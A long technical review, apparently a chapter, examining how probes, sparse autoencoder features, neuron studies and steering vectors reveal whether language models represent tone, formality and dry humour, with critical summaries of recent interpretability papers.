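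They took the vectors that the model stores for words at its output step, averaged those for 50 very pleasant words and 50 very unpleasant ones, and subtracted one average from the other. Projecting a hidden state onto the resulting direction gives its valence, or pleasantness, which they scaled to run from −1 to 1. This method is less likely than a trained probe to fit the sarcasm labels by accident, because the direction doesn't depend on them. At the end of the sentence, Qwen2.5-0.5B's valence was 0.19 lower for the sarcastic version than for the sincere one, although the quotations were identical. At the key positive word, such as "well", it was 0.22 lower. In Llama-3.2-3B, the drops were 0.20 and 0.16. The sarcastic and literally negative versions had nearly the same valence, differing by less than 0.15 in 81.5% of pairs.

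Liu and colleagues conclude that the hidden states reflect the situation and not just the usual associations of the words. The results support that, but they don't show that the model represents sarcasm. The sarcastic and negative versions share the same bad event, while the sincere one has a good event, so the whole pattern could arise if unpleasantness carried over from the context to the words that follow. The comparison lacks a bad event followed by a sincerely positive remark, such as someone who has just lost a match saying that the other side played well. If valence fell just as far there, the drop would have nothing to do with sarcasm. Even if it didn't, a fall in pleasantness may not be the right thing to look for in dry humour. Much dry humour lacks the target that sarcasm usually has, and a remark such as "The rain will be fine" could be affectionate.

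### Do people's labels fit the model?

All the trained probes above depend on labels people chose, and a model may divide things up differently, as with the stones in Othello. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2026) bears on this indirectly. The researchers collected 240 sentences, 40 in each of six categories: conventional, idiomatic, emotional, funny, sarcastic and Gen Z slang. They altered half the sentences in each category to remove the relevant feature. For example, "I love your shirt, for now" counts as sarcastic, and "I love your shirt" is its altered partner. They had 211 students and several language models rate the sentences from 1 to 10 on 40 questions, such as whether the sentence is sarcastic, loud or sentimental. Each student rated about 32 sentences, and the models rated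 them all.

They then tested whether a model's average ratings matched the students' and whether the model and the students treated the same pairs of sentences as similar. For the second test, they treated the 40 ratings of each sentence as a point in a 40-dimensional space, calculated the distance between every two sentences, and correlated the model's distances with the students'. With the basic prompt, GPT-4 had a correlation of 0.74 on the ratings and 0.63 on the distances, while Mistral-7B had 0.68 and 0.49. On both measures, alignment was generally best for conventional and emotional sentences and worse for idioms, jokes, sarcasm and slang. Among three Gemma models with 9, 27 and 31 billion parameters, the larger ones did better on some categories and worse on others, and funny sentences remained one of the weaker categories.

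The distances come from the ratings that the models wrote out, so despite the title, the study is not evidence about hidden states. A model could give odd ratings while its hidden states separated the jokes perfectly. The students also had the advantage of being able to compare each sentence with the others they had just seen, whereas the models received every sentence and question separately. The study does give a reason to be suspicious of labels for humour in particular. A probe for "funny" is based on the students' category, and judging by their ratings, these models do not quite share it. The risk of a mismatch is greater for dry humour, because people often disagree about whether a remark was a joke.

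### What a successful probe would establish

A probe can detect information in a model's hidden states that has little effect on the model's behaviour, as Mistral's assistant version shows. Von Rütte and colleagues could detect from its hidden states, with about 85% accuracy, whether a reply was appropriate. Yet the model complied with 89.1% of test prompts drawn from a collection balanced between toxic and harmless requests, while Llama-2-chat complied with 48.4%.

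A probe for dry humour that passed every control described above would establish only the first reading, that tone is readable, and only for one layer of one model and one kind of text. A probe is a separate program that researchers attach afterwards, and the model would write the same replies without it, so evidence that the model uses the information has to come from steering or erasure. Even a probe on the state just before the reply would only show that the tone is predictable from that state.

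A failed probe is weak evidence as well. The researchers may have chosen the wrong tokens, the model may represent dryness in a nonlinear way that a linear probe can't detect, or it may track several kinds of dryness that the researchers grouped under one label.

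## Looking for tone among sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) partly avoids a probe's dependence on people's labels. It is a second network that learns a large dictionary of vectors from a model's hidden states without labels. Researchers can then search the dictionary for vectors that are active on text with a particular tone.

### How an SAE builds its dictionary

A model with 4,096 numbers in its hidden state probably represents far more than 4,096 properties, each as a direction. Those directions can't all be at right angles to each other, so each number contributes to representing many unrelated properties and means little by itself. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to recover the directions.

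An ordinary autoencoder, as *Position* (2025) explains, squeezes its input into a shorter list of numbers and rebuilds the input from that list. The list in an SAE can be longer than the input, but nearly all of its entries must be zero for any given input. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized model from Anthropic. For each hidden state $h$, such an SAE first computes how active each feature $i$ is,

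$$f_i = \max(0,\; e_i \cdot h + b_i)$$

and then rebuilds the hidden state as a weighted sum:

$$\hat h = b + \sum_i f_i v_i$$

The vector $e_i$ detects the feature and $v_i$ is the feature's direction, so each entry has separate vectors for detecting a property and for adding it. Training adjusts all the vectors and offsets to make

$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \lVert v_i \rVert$$

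as small as possible on average. The first term is the error in rebuilding $h$. The second, which $\lambda$ scales, penalises activity. Without it the SAE could simply copy the numbers through, which would explain nothing. The length $\lVert v_i \rVert$ is there because training could otherwise evade the penalty by making every $f_i$ tiny and every $v_i$ correspondingly long. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a simpler version of the penalty without the lengths. Other SAEs just cap the number of active features. The one in *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) has 82,944 features, and at most 64 can be active on any token.

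The largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained had about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 were active on a token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the hidden states. The unexplained variance, up to 35%, could include some of what the model represents about tone. About 65% of the features were "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

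### How a feature gets its label

Sparse autoencoder features have no labels after training, so researchers usually collect the texts on which a feature is most active and ask a language model what they have in common. Templeton and colleagues then checked whether the concept is really present when the feature is active, and whether changing the feature's activity changes the output to match. One feature's strongest activations were nearly all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, while weaker ones included other landmarks. When the researchers raised the feature's activity to ten times its maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. They found it harder to measure whether a feature is active on every text that fits its label.

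The dictionary is learned without tone labels, so unlike a probe, it can't overfit to them, and it may contain distinctions that nobody thought to label. *Position* recommends SAEs for discovering unknowns of this kind. But researchers still decide afterwards which features to call tone, and that choice brings back some of the problems of probes. If none of 131,072 features had anything to do with dryness, a statistical test with a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand would still pick out about 131 of them. Researchers also need a list of things to look for. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* derived candidate labels from model-generated books and used them to guide the search.

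### Informal register in three languages

The most careful search for something close to tone is *A Universal Vibe?*, an EMNLP paper by Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026), though it provides evidence about informality rather than humour. It tests whether Gemma-2-9B-IT, a nine-billion-parameter chat model from Google, represents slang separately in each language or shares part of that representation across languages.

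The researchers chose words with both a literal and a slang sense, so that a feature could not detect slang from vocabulary alone. "Fire" is literal in a sentence about London burning and slang in "That movie was straight fire." The English data had 2,835 examples of 130 words, the Hebrew 4,527 of 18 words and the Russian 1,259 of 15 words. GPT-4o-mini labelled many of the examples as slang or literal, and in hand-checked samples at least 92% of the examples it labelled as slang were slang.

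The researchers took the hidden states at the ambiguous word itself, at layers 9 and 20, and ran them through existing SAEs with 131,072 features per layer. They ranked each feature by how much more often it was active on slang,

$$\Delta_i = s_i - t_i$$

where $s_i$ is the share of slang tokens that activated feature $i$ and $t_i$ is the share of literal tokens that did.

At layer 20, for example, feature 35440 was active on 59.9% of the English slang tokens and 7.8% of the literal ones, so its $\Delta$ was 52 percentage points. Its $\Delta$ was 21 points in Hebrew and 27.5 in Russian.

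The top-100 lists for the three languages had nine features in common at layer 9 and ten at layer 20. About 30 features at each layer were on two lists, and most were on only one (209 at layer 9 and 210 at layer 20).

If each list were a random draw of 100 from 131,072 features, we would expect only about 0.00006 features to be on all three, compared with the nine or ten observed. That baseline is much too low, because features that are often active have more chances to differ between slang and literal examples by accident, and the same features may be often active in every language. Kialy and colleagues therefore shuffled the slang and literal labels within each language 10,000 times and recomputed the lists. The shuffled lists shared 0.74 features on average and never more than 7. The observed overlap is therefore very unlikely to be luck, but five or six shared features would have been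 much less convincing than the random-draw calculation suggests.

The researchers describe the shared features as a geometrically coherent "informal register subspace". To measure coherence, they averaged the cosine similarity between the directions of every two shared features. They divided this by the average absolute similarity between the shared features and randomly chosen ones, and called the result an island score:

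$$\frac{0.065}{0.0150} \approx 4.3 \;\text{ at layer 9}, \qquad \frac{0.152}{0.0195} \approx 7.8 \;\text{ at layer 20}$$

These ratios are large mainly because unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost exactly at right angles. A cosine of 0.152 corresponds to an angle of 81 degrees, and 0.065 to 86 degrees. The shared features point in more similar directions than chance would produce, but they form a loose cluster, nowhere near a single direction. If we average ten vectors of equal length with a mean pairwise cosine of 0.152, each has a cosine of about 0.49 with the average, compared with 0.32 for ten vectors at right angles to each other.

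The "island" is a group of dictionary directions, not a region where hidden states of one kind gather. Informal texts could activate some of these features even if their hidden states were scattered all over latent space. Showing that they form a region would have required examining where the hidden states themselves lie.

### Does the shared group control formality?

Kialy and colleagues next averaged the directions of the ten shared features from layer 20, scaled the result to length 1, and added a multiple $\alpha$ of it to the hidden state at every token the model generated. They tested six values of $\alpha$, from −150 (formal) to 100 (informal), on 20 sentence openings in each of nine languages, six of which had not been used to choose the features. GPT-4o-mini rated the completions from 0 (very informal) to 1 (very formal). In the table, a correlation of −1 would mean that formality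 fell in a perfect straight line as $\alpha$ increased. The last column compares the automatic ratings with a person's ratings of 30 completions.

| Language | Used to choose the features | Correlation of $\alpha$ with formality | Agreement with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Yes | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| Hebrew | Yes | −0.40 | 0.47 |
| Russian | Yes | −0.51 | 0.37 |
| German | No | −0.46 | 0.80 |
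| Japanese | No | −0.51 | Not measured |
| Hindi | No | −0.43 | Not measured |
| Thai | No | −0.50 | Not measured |
| Georgian | No | −0.33 | Not measured |
| Amharic | No | −0.44 | Not measured |

In the six new languages, average formality fell from 0.55 with the strongest formal steering to 0.25 with the strongest informal steering. The model continued the opening "Yo, that party was" with "LIT last night!" when steered to be informal, and with a remark about having met some interesting people when steered to be formal. About 90% of completions stayed in the right language, and most of the rest switched to English.

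These correlations are moderate. A straight-line fit on $\alpha$ accounts for between 11% and 26% of the variation in formality, and the rest comes from factors like the opening, random sampling and rating errors. Across the four languages with human ratings, the agreement was 0.62. Random rating errors would normally weaken a correlation, not create one. To check whether GPT-4o-mini mistakes garbled text for informal text, which would be a more serious problem, the researchers steered with five random sets of ten features in English and German. Average formality barely changed. So the shared features do affect register in this model, and the transfer to Japanese or Thai is hard to explain if they only represent particular slang words.

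It is less clear that the cluster's geometry matters. Steering with the nine shared features of layer 9, which form the looser group, worked somewhat better in the three original languages, with correlations of −0.62 to −0.64. Kialy and colleagues conclude that coherence and power to steer are distinct. The difference may also arise because hidden-state vectors usually get longer in later layers, so a push of the same size changes an early state proportionally more.

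They also steered each of the original languages with features from the other two languages' top-20 lists, excluding any that were also in the steered language's own top 20. The correlations were between −0.63 and −0.77. Correlations depend on the choice of steering strengths (with only −150, 0 and 150, the English figure for the shared features is −0.79), so small differences between them are not a reliable basis for ranking the sets. But features outside the shared group evidently also carry a good deal of the signal.

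The study covers only one model, and it uses slang as a stand-in for register. People can also write informally through loose syntax or contractions, which a measurement at one word is likely to miss. Some of the evidence comes from very few words, with five making up 78.5% of the Hebrew slang examples. One of the better single features, 93521 at layer 20, was right 97% of the time when active but missed three quarters of the slang.

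For dry humour, the bigger problem is that the slang and literal senses differ in more than register, as Kialy and colleagues acknowledge. "Sick" means ill when said literally of a person but wonderful when said in slang of a car. Some of what they found may therefore be enthusiasm, which is roughly what a dry reply lacks. Still, their method of holding the words constant and comparing the count of shared features with the count under shuffled labels would work for sentences such as "The rain will be fine", using different subjects instead of different languages.

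### The feature labelled "humor"

Neuronpedia, a website where researchers publish SAE dictionaries, lists a feature labelled "humor" for the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B. It is number 58,658 in a dictionary of 131,072 features at layer 19, and it is active on one in 2,000 tokens. The dictionary comes from Andy Arditi's project on misaligned personas. Research on such personas has also found features for sarcasm and satire.

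Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, wrote the label from the texts on which the feature was most active. The label therefore shows only that Gemini picked humour as what those texts had in common. They could be jokes, but they could also be texts about humour, such as a film review that calls a comedy hilarious or an article on the psychology of laughter.

Neuronpedia gives one GPT-2 feature two automatic labels, which differ on whether it responds to humour or to mentions of humour. GPT-3.5 described it as "instances of humor or jokes within text", and GPT-4o-mini as "references to humor in various contexts". If the first label is right, the feature might be active on "The rain will be fine", but if the second is right it would not be, because the sentence doesn't mention humour.

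Neuronpedia also lists the tokens that a feature's direction makes more likely. For the Llama feature, "amused" comes first with a score of 0.09 and "hilarious" has 0.07, but "pause" and fragments of code score about the same. Two features in a different dictionary, also on Neuronpedia, have lists that are much more clearly about humour. The first has "humor", "humour" and "jokes" at the top, with scores of up to 0.44. The second, five layers later, also promotes "comedy" and "satire", with scores of up to 0.51. Both are active on about 1% of tokens, some 20 times as often as the Llama feature. They are easier to interpret, but a direction that promotes the words "humor" and "jokes" may have more to do with discussing humour than with being funny. The Llama feature's mixed list could mean that it represents a manner that isn't tied to particular words, or just that "humor" is a poor label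 for it.

Humour labels appear in more than one dictionary, including Neuronpedia's set for studying how GPT-2 features split, so they probably aren't an accident of one training run. But these labels don't show that a feature is active on dry jokes, that the model uses it when writing, or that it is active before a reply begins.

### Neurons for humour and sarcasm

Other researchers examine neurons, the units in a model's layers, instead of sparse autoencoder features. In *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for neurons specific to six emotions and four rhetorical devices: metaphor, hyperbole, humour and sarcasm. They measured how often each neuron was active on each kind of text, then used an entropy score to select the 1% whose activity was most concentrated in particular kinds. Most of the selected neurons were in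 the top layers, with little activity in the first 25 of the 32.

Setting the humour neurons to zero raised the model's accuracy at recognising humour by 10.7 points, and replacing their activity with an average raised it by 7.2. Accuracy should have fallen if these neurons help the model recognise humour. The same interventions on the sarcasm neurons did lower accuracy, by 4.2 and 5.8 points. Zheng and colleagues suspect that other neurons compensate when the humour neurons are switched off.

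The selection formula may be part of the trouble. For the rhetorical devices, the score is

$$H = -\sum_r P_r \log P_r$$

where $P_r$ is the share of tokens in texts of kind $r$ on which the neuron is active. Entropy measures concentration only if the shares add up to 1, and these need not. A neuron that is active on 0.1% of tokens of all four kinds scores 0.03, while one that is active on half the humorous tokens and no others scores 0.35. If the researchers applied the formula as printed, a nearly silent neuron would count as more specialised than a real humour detector.

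To fix this, they selected neurons by how much each one's average activity differed between the two kinds of text, and damped them instead of silencing them. This lowered accuracy on every task, by 4.3 points for humour and 10.6 for sarcasm. But the procedure made the selection threshold stricter and the damping stronger whenever accuracy failed to fall on a separate development set, and adjusting a method until performance drops will usually produce a drop. The drop also appeared on new datasets, which helps, but the obvious control would be to run the same procedure on randomly chosen neurons.

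Zheng and colleagues also increased the neurons' activity and found that the model assigned more sentences to the target category. The increase might simply make the model more likely to answer "humorous" for any sentence. All these tests concern how the model classifies other people's text, so they are not evidence about how it writes.

### Features that split, merge and go missing

The features in a dictionary depend on its size. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in their dictionary of a million features, two in the dictionary of four million and eleven in the largest. So the question of whether a model has a humour feature may have no answer unless we specify the dictionary.

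The training penalty can even create a dry humour feature when the model represents dry humour only as joking plus restraint. In the toy model of this case, the average hidden state for dry humour is $(4,3,0)$. A dictionary with the directions $(1,0,0)$ for joking and $(0,1,0)$ for restraint rebuilds this state with activities of 4 and 3, at a penalty of $7\lambda$. A third entry, $(0.8,0.6,0)$, can rebuild it alone with an activity of 5, at a penalty of $5\lambda$. Both reconstructions are exact, so training favours the dedicated entry if dry humour is common enough to justify one, even though the interaction contrast is still zero.

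In the larger dictionary, the joking feature would also stop activating on dry jokes. Researchers call it absorption when a specific feature takes over some of the cases of a general one. Someone who read only the texts that activate the joking feature would still label it "jokes" and would have no reason to suspect that it misses the dry ones.

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested how common such gaps are. For each feature, they collected 15 texts that activated it, had GPT-4.1-mini write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts also activated it. They focused on a dictionary of a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that activated on a fifth or fewer. People judged 79% of the new texts that failed to activate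 the feature indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of real activating texts, so bad imitations don't explain the failures.

Only 6% of the interpretable features were this unreliable, which is fairly reassuring. The average fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. A bigger worry for dry humour is that Tian and colleagues left out rare features and any that stopped responding when they cut the text to ten tokens on either side of the active token. These exclusions removed 79% of features in the largest dictionaries. "The rain will be fine" is dry only because of the question before it, so a feature for dry humour could well be among those they left out.

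A missing feature is also weak evidence that the model doesn't represent a concept. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them. The model may represent a concept that has no feature of its own by combining several others. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City.

Even a reliable feature may not be a unit of the model's own computation. Liu and Deng (2026) object in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* that labels based on activating texts are only correlational. They instead computed which tokens each feature promotes and tested whether those tokens formed a coherent group, such as "trust", "trusted" and "distrust". On average across layers, about a quarter of the features in two Gemma-2 models passed. In the larger Gemma model and in Llama-3.1-8B, switching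 off features that passed changed the score of the associated token far more than switching off comparable features that failed, so their link to the output is causal. A feature for dryness would probably fail the test, because no set of words is characteristic of deadpan delivery. It could still be meaningful, but its label would need support from steering or some other intervention.

### Do features refute holism about meaning?

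Some philosophers, called holists, hold that an expression's meaning depends partly on its relations to other expressions in the language. Language models seem to fit this view, since they place words with similar meanings close together. In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026) considers whether SAE features undermine it. The meaning of "king" may be a sum of features such as *masculine*, *royal* and *leader*, in which case it is close to "queen" only because the two words share some of these features.

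One argument for this view is that if an SAE can rebuild a hidden state from features, those features must be parts of that state. Grindrod replies with an analogy. If we printed every English word on its own sheet and cut each sheet into ten strips, many strips would be interchangeable and we could rebuild the words from them, but the strips would not be parts of the words' meanings.

Older objections to breaking meanings into parts come mostly from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Few words besides "bachelor" have convincing definitions, and children don't seem to learn basic meanings first and then combine them. Grindrod thinks features offer some reply. A feature can contribute by degrees instead of being either present or absent, which may be why tidy definitions failed, and features that a network extracts from vast amounts of real usage are a new kind of evidence. Another of Fodor's objections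 is harder to answer, and Grindrod leaves it open. If "red" means *coloured* plus something else, that something else should be a possible meaning by itself, but nothing could have it without being coloured. Allowing degrees makes this worse, since it is unclear what half the usual amount of *royal* would mean.

Grindrod's main case against treating features as the building blocks of word meanings comes from looking at actual features. When an SAE processes "growing" in a sentence from *Moby Dick*, four features contribute noticeably. They respond to forms of "grow", to words ending in "-ing", to first-person passages about time, and to verbs involving the body. The first captures nearly all of the meaning, and it is hardly more basic than the word itself. Random samples from a larger model include features for salt, air conditioning systems and pilot credentials. Bigger dictionaries tend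 to make features even more specific, for instance by replacing *blue* and *square* with *blue square*. Grindrod concludes that features are further items alongside words, with their own places in the same network of similarities.

That seems right about current SAEs, but it gives holism only limited support. The *Moby Dick* example comes from a one-layer model, and Grindrod admits to picking it. The random samples rely on automatic labels, and Grindrod suspects that one label in the "growing" example is partly wrong. Better methods might still find more basic features. Even a complete list of basic meanings would be compatible with holism if every word were related to every item on it.

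The holist's network would also have infinitely many points, because features are directions and there are infinitely many directions between any two. Grindrod answers that most of the points in between mean nothing, as nobody expects a concept halfway between salt and air conditioning. This answer fits tone less well, because a slightly dry reply may well lie halfway between a plain one and a dry one. Grindrod allows that some meanings, such as how tall counts as "tall", vary continuously. A holist could treat dryness as one point in the network that applies to different degrees, but meanings that come in degrees also made the rival view more plausible.

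## Adding and removing tone directions

Probes and SAE features can locate information about tone, but to find out whether the model uses it, researchers have to alter the hidden states and check whether the text changes to match. Steering adds a direction $v$ to the hidden state $h$ while the model runs:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative $\alpha$ pushes the other way. Erasure removes whatever $h$ already has along the direction. If $v$ has length 1, the formula is

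$$h' = h - (v \cdot h)\,v$$

and to erase a subspace we subtract one such term for each of its perpendicular directions. In both cases the later layers compute from $h'$ instead of $h$.

In the toy model where dry humour is only joking plus restraint, the average dry state is $(4,3,0)$. Erasing the joking direction $(1,0,0)$ turns it into $(0,3,0)$, the average for restrained, serious text. Adding three times the restraint direction $(0,1,0)$ to the overt-joke average $(4,0,0)$ gives $(4,3,0)$. If the language model uses these directions, erasing joking should make a dry reply earnest, and adding restraint should make an overt joke dry.

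Successful steering shows that adding $v$ is enough to change the tone. If erasing $v$ removes the tone, the model needs $v$ to produce it, which is closer to what people mean when they say a model uses a representation. Failures are harder to interpret. Steering can fail because the layer or strength was wrong, and after erasure, later layers may recover the tone from other tokens or from a second copy of the same information.

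### Controls

Any large disturbance to the hidden states will change the text somehow, so a steering experiment needs a control. The usual one is a random direction of the same length. This is a weak control, because a random direction will be almost at right angles to everything the model represents.

Steering with the vector for a different tone is a stricter control. If the formality vector increases restraint as much as the "restraint" vector does, the "restraint" vector may only be making the text look more polished. The vector for the opposite tone should make the text less restrained. If a judge rates that text as more restrained too, the judge is probably reacting to something other than restraint.

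Researchers also have to check that the text is still fluent and still answers the question. This matters more for dry humour than for most tones, because nonsense in a flat voice can pass for deadpan.

### Four tones, good news and bad news

*Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* uses all of these controls. The researchers had GPT-4o invent everyday events, such as a restaurant changing the time of a reservation, each with a good and a bad outcome, and kept 221 of them. GPT-4o wrote eight versions of each outcome, four in different tones (formal, casual, enthusiastic and restrained) and four for different audiences (specialists, the general public, children and peers), for a total of $221 \times 8 \times 2 = 3{,}536$ texts. Its instructions defined "restrained" as understated and measured wording. One person who saw 40 pairs without labels matched every pair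 to the right tones. The researchers ran the texts through chat versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B.

For event $s$ in tone $u$, the difference between the good and the bad version is

$$\Delta_{s,u} = h(x^{+}_{s,u}) - h(x^{-}_{s,u})$$

The researchers averaged these differences over 155 events and all eight tones and audiences, then scaled the result to length 1 to get a shared sentiment direction, $B$. They also averaged the differences for 33 other events, separately for tones and audiences. These averages had a median cosine similarity of 0.953 to 0.975 with $B$. In individual pairs of texts, however, $B$ accounted for only 0.17 to 0.30 of the squared length of the difference, so sentiment may not be a single direction.

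Averaging explains how both can be true. Suppose each difference has a shared part of length $a$ along $B$ and another part of length $b$, at right angles to $B$, that is unrelated from one event to the next. In an average of $n$ differences the shared part stays the same, while the unrelated parts mostly cancel and their squared length falls to about $b^2/n$. The cosine similarity between the average and $B$ is then

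$$\frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2 + b^2/n}}$$

If $B$ accounts for a fifth of the squared length of each difference, then $b^2 = 4a^2$, and the cosine is 0.45 for a single difference and 0.94 for an average of 33. So we should expect a figure around 0.95 even if most of each difference is unrelated to $B$.

The researchers subtracted the component along $B$ and tested whether the remainder depended on tone. They assigned each remainder from an unseen event to the tone with the nearest average. With last-token states, accuracy was 33 to 36 percentage points above the 95th percentile for shuffled labels. The four tone averages span at most three dimensions after their common mean is subtracted, and two dimensions captured 92% to 95% of the variation among them. The directions for individual tones also reappeared in the unseen events at every layer of all three models.

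The researchers then erased this three-dimensional tone subspace from the remainders. On a combined measure of how well the tones could be told apart, 46% of the signal was left in Llama, 50% in Gemma and 54% in Mistral. Erasing three random dimensions left about 100%, but that is a weak control, since three random dimensions out of 4,096 contain on average 0.07% of the squared length. Erasing subspaces fitted to the same texts with shuffled tone labels, a fairer comparison, left 97% to 98%.

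It is easy to misread what they erased. Each $\Delta$ compares two texts in the same tone, so anything the tone adds equally to good and bad news cancels out. The tone subspace contains only the ways in which tone alters the difference between good and bad news, for example

$$(\mu_{\text{restrained},+} - \mu_{\text{restrained},-}) - (\mu_{\text{casual},+} - \mu_{\text{casual},-})$$

This has the same form as the interaction contrast for dry humour, with the outcome in place of the joke. In these models, the average state for restrained bad news differs from the sum of a restraint part and a bad-news part. That makes it more plausible that joking and restraint also combine into something extra, although nobody tested that here. Differences in vocabulary could also explain the result. The formal text about the restaurant calls the news "inadequately communicated", while the casual one calls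 the message confusing, and the study has no bag-of-words baseline to rule this explanation out.

The researchers also erased the tone subspace from saved hidden states after the model had finished running, so no model wrote or classified anything without it. Like a probe, this shows only where tone information is. When Tigges and colleagues erased the sentiment direction, the model got worse at judging film reviews, which is evidence that the model used that direction.

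The steering experiment, which covered only Llama, tested whether the model uses its representation of tone. It used a different kind of vector: the average hidden state for one tone minus the average over all four tones for the same event and outcome, with the component along $B$ removed. This vector represents the effect of tone itself, which had cancelled out of the erasure experiment. Each prompt asked for one sentence in a particular tone while the vector pushed towards another. GPT-4o first checked that the unsteered sentence was closer to the tone in the prompt, and 152 of 160 prompts passed. Without being told which was which, it then compared the steered sentence with sentences from four controls: no steering, a random direction, a wrong tone and the opposite tone.

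| Tone in the prompt | Tone of the vector | Wins over all four controls | Wins over the wrong tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | Casual | 158 of 160 | 38 of 40 |
| Casual | Formal | 160 of 160 | 40 of 40 |
| Restrained | Enthusiastic | 128 of 160 | 34 of 40 |
| Enthusiastic | Restrained | 118 of 128 | 22 of 32 |

In total the steered sentence won 564 of 608 comparisons, and 150 of the 152 steered sentences kept the good or bad outcome. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, chose the steered sentence in 569 of the same comparisons. The formal–casual direction also worked on human writing as well as GPT-4o's. A person wrote 20 pairs of formal and casual sentences about ten unseen events, and the direction ordered 18 of the pairs correctly, while random directions averaged about ten. In a smaller test with audiences, steering text for specialists towards children beat steering it in a random direction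 in 19 of 20 comparisons.

This is strong evidence that a tone vector can change Llama's tone without changing its message. None of the four tones is humorous, though. "Restrained" is the closest to dry delivery, and it had the weakest result against the wrong tone, with 22 wins, 1 tie and 9 losses. That would be unsurprising if the wrong tone was formal, because formal wording tends to be restrained too. The result may also depend on the judge, as Claude Sonnet 5 recorded only 4 losses for the restrained vector across all four controls.

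### Do readers notice?

Most steering studies use language models as judges. Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, had 190 people rate the text instead. They built vectors for six emotions from about 54,000 labelled Reddit comments, using the difference of means between the target emotion and the others. They added these vectors at every layer of an uncensored version of Llama 3 8B, at eight strengths from 0 to 0.35. Each participant rated 48 texts that the model had written for one prompt, scoring each text from 0 to 7 for all six emotions and for comprehensibility.

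| Target emotion | Rating without steering | Rating at the highest strength |
|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 | 4.86 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 4.80 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.83 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 3.54 |
| Anger | 0.91 | 3.10 |
| Surprise | 1.47 | 1.18 |

Readers noticed the change for five of the six emotions, but not for surprise. Joy peaked at 4.63, one step below the highest strength. The Reddit collection had about seven times as many comments for surprise as for disgust or fear, so a lack of data can't explain the failure with surprise. Surprise may be harder to convey because it depends on a mismatch between what somebody expected and what happened, and adding emotional words doesn't create one. Dry humour also depends on a mismatch, between the remark and the situation, so a vector for it might fail in the same way.

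The paper's abstract gives effect sizes of 0.616 for disgust and 0.540 for fear, measured as the share of variation that a factor accounts for once the others are set aside. In the results, these figures are for the choice of target emotion, and those for steering strength are much lower, at 0.291 for disgust and 0.113 for fear.

Comprehensibility held up until a strength of about 0.15 and then declined, fastest for disgust and surprise. The researchers added the vector at every layer at this strength. If the vectors were the same at all 32 layers, the additions would total $32 \times 0.15 = 4.8$ times the natural difference between the target emotion and the rest.

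An automatic classifier's scores for disgust, fear and sadness had correlations above 0.97 with human ratings across the eight steering strengths, but the classifier missed side effects that people noticed. People found that texts steered towards anger also sounded disgusted and sad, whereas the classifier's scores for emotions other than the target mostly stayed flat or fell. An automatic classifier for dryness could similarly give a high score to a reply that people would find dry but also contemptuous.

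Individual raters disagreed a lot. For the five emotions that worked, the reliability of a single rater was between 0.24 and 0.43, while the reliability of the average of ten raters was between 0.71 and 0.87. Raters would probably agree even less about dry humour, so a human test would need many raters for each reply.

### Some styles resist steering

Emotions and formality may be unusually easy to steer. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) tested steering vectors for 36 writing traits in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each trait, they had the model answer questions under instructions to show the trait and under instructions to avoid it, then took the difference between the mean activations. They used a judge model to choose the layer and strength that gave the strongest trait while keeping the text coherent.

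Formal tone, informal tone, bullet points and rhetorical questions were among the ten traits that responded best to steering in both models. Rhyme, conditional sentences and screenplay style were among the ten that responded worst. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that steering works best for traits that affect the whole text and resemble how models already write, and worst for unconventional devices that matter only in certain places, such as the end of a line of verse. Dry humour needs restraint throughout the reply, but it also needs the joke to come at the right point, which a vector that pushes equally hard on every token may not achieve.

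Their list includes sarcasm, but the instruction was to be "blatantly sarcastic", so we could learn little about understatement even from perfect results for that trait.

Vectors that worked on short questions often worked less well when the model had to write an email or, especially, a summary. The tweet style was an exception and became stronger on the new tasks. How much the other vectors weakened is hard to judge, because the researchers used GPT-4.1-mini to score answers to the short questions from 0 to 100 but GPT-4o to score the other tasks from −2 to 2.

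### Adding joking and restraint together

If dry humour is only joking plus restraint, we should be able to produce it by adding a vector for each. None of the studies here tested this pair, but Subbiah and colleagues tested other combinations. With two vectors, the average score for the traits fell by 20 to 40 points out of 100 in Qwen and by 16 to 26 in Llama, compared with using each vector alone. With four vectors on the email and summary tasks, most methods expressed the traits weakly or not at all.

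How much this says about the models depends on how the researchers combined the vectors. In the method that generally kept the text most coherent, they scaled each vector to length 1 and took the mean:

$$h' = h + \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{v_j}{\lVert v_j \rVert}$$

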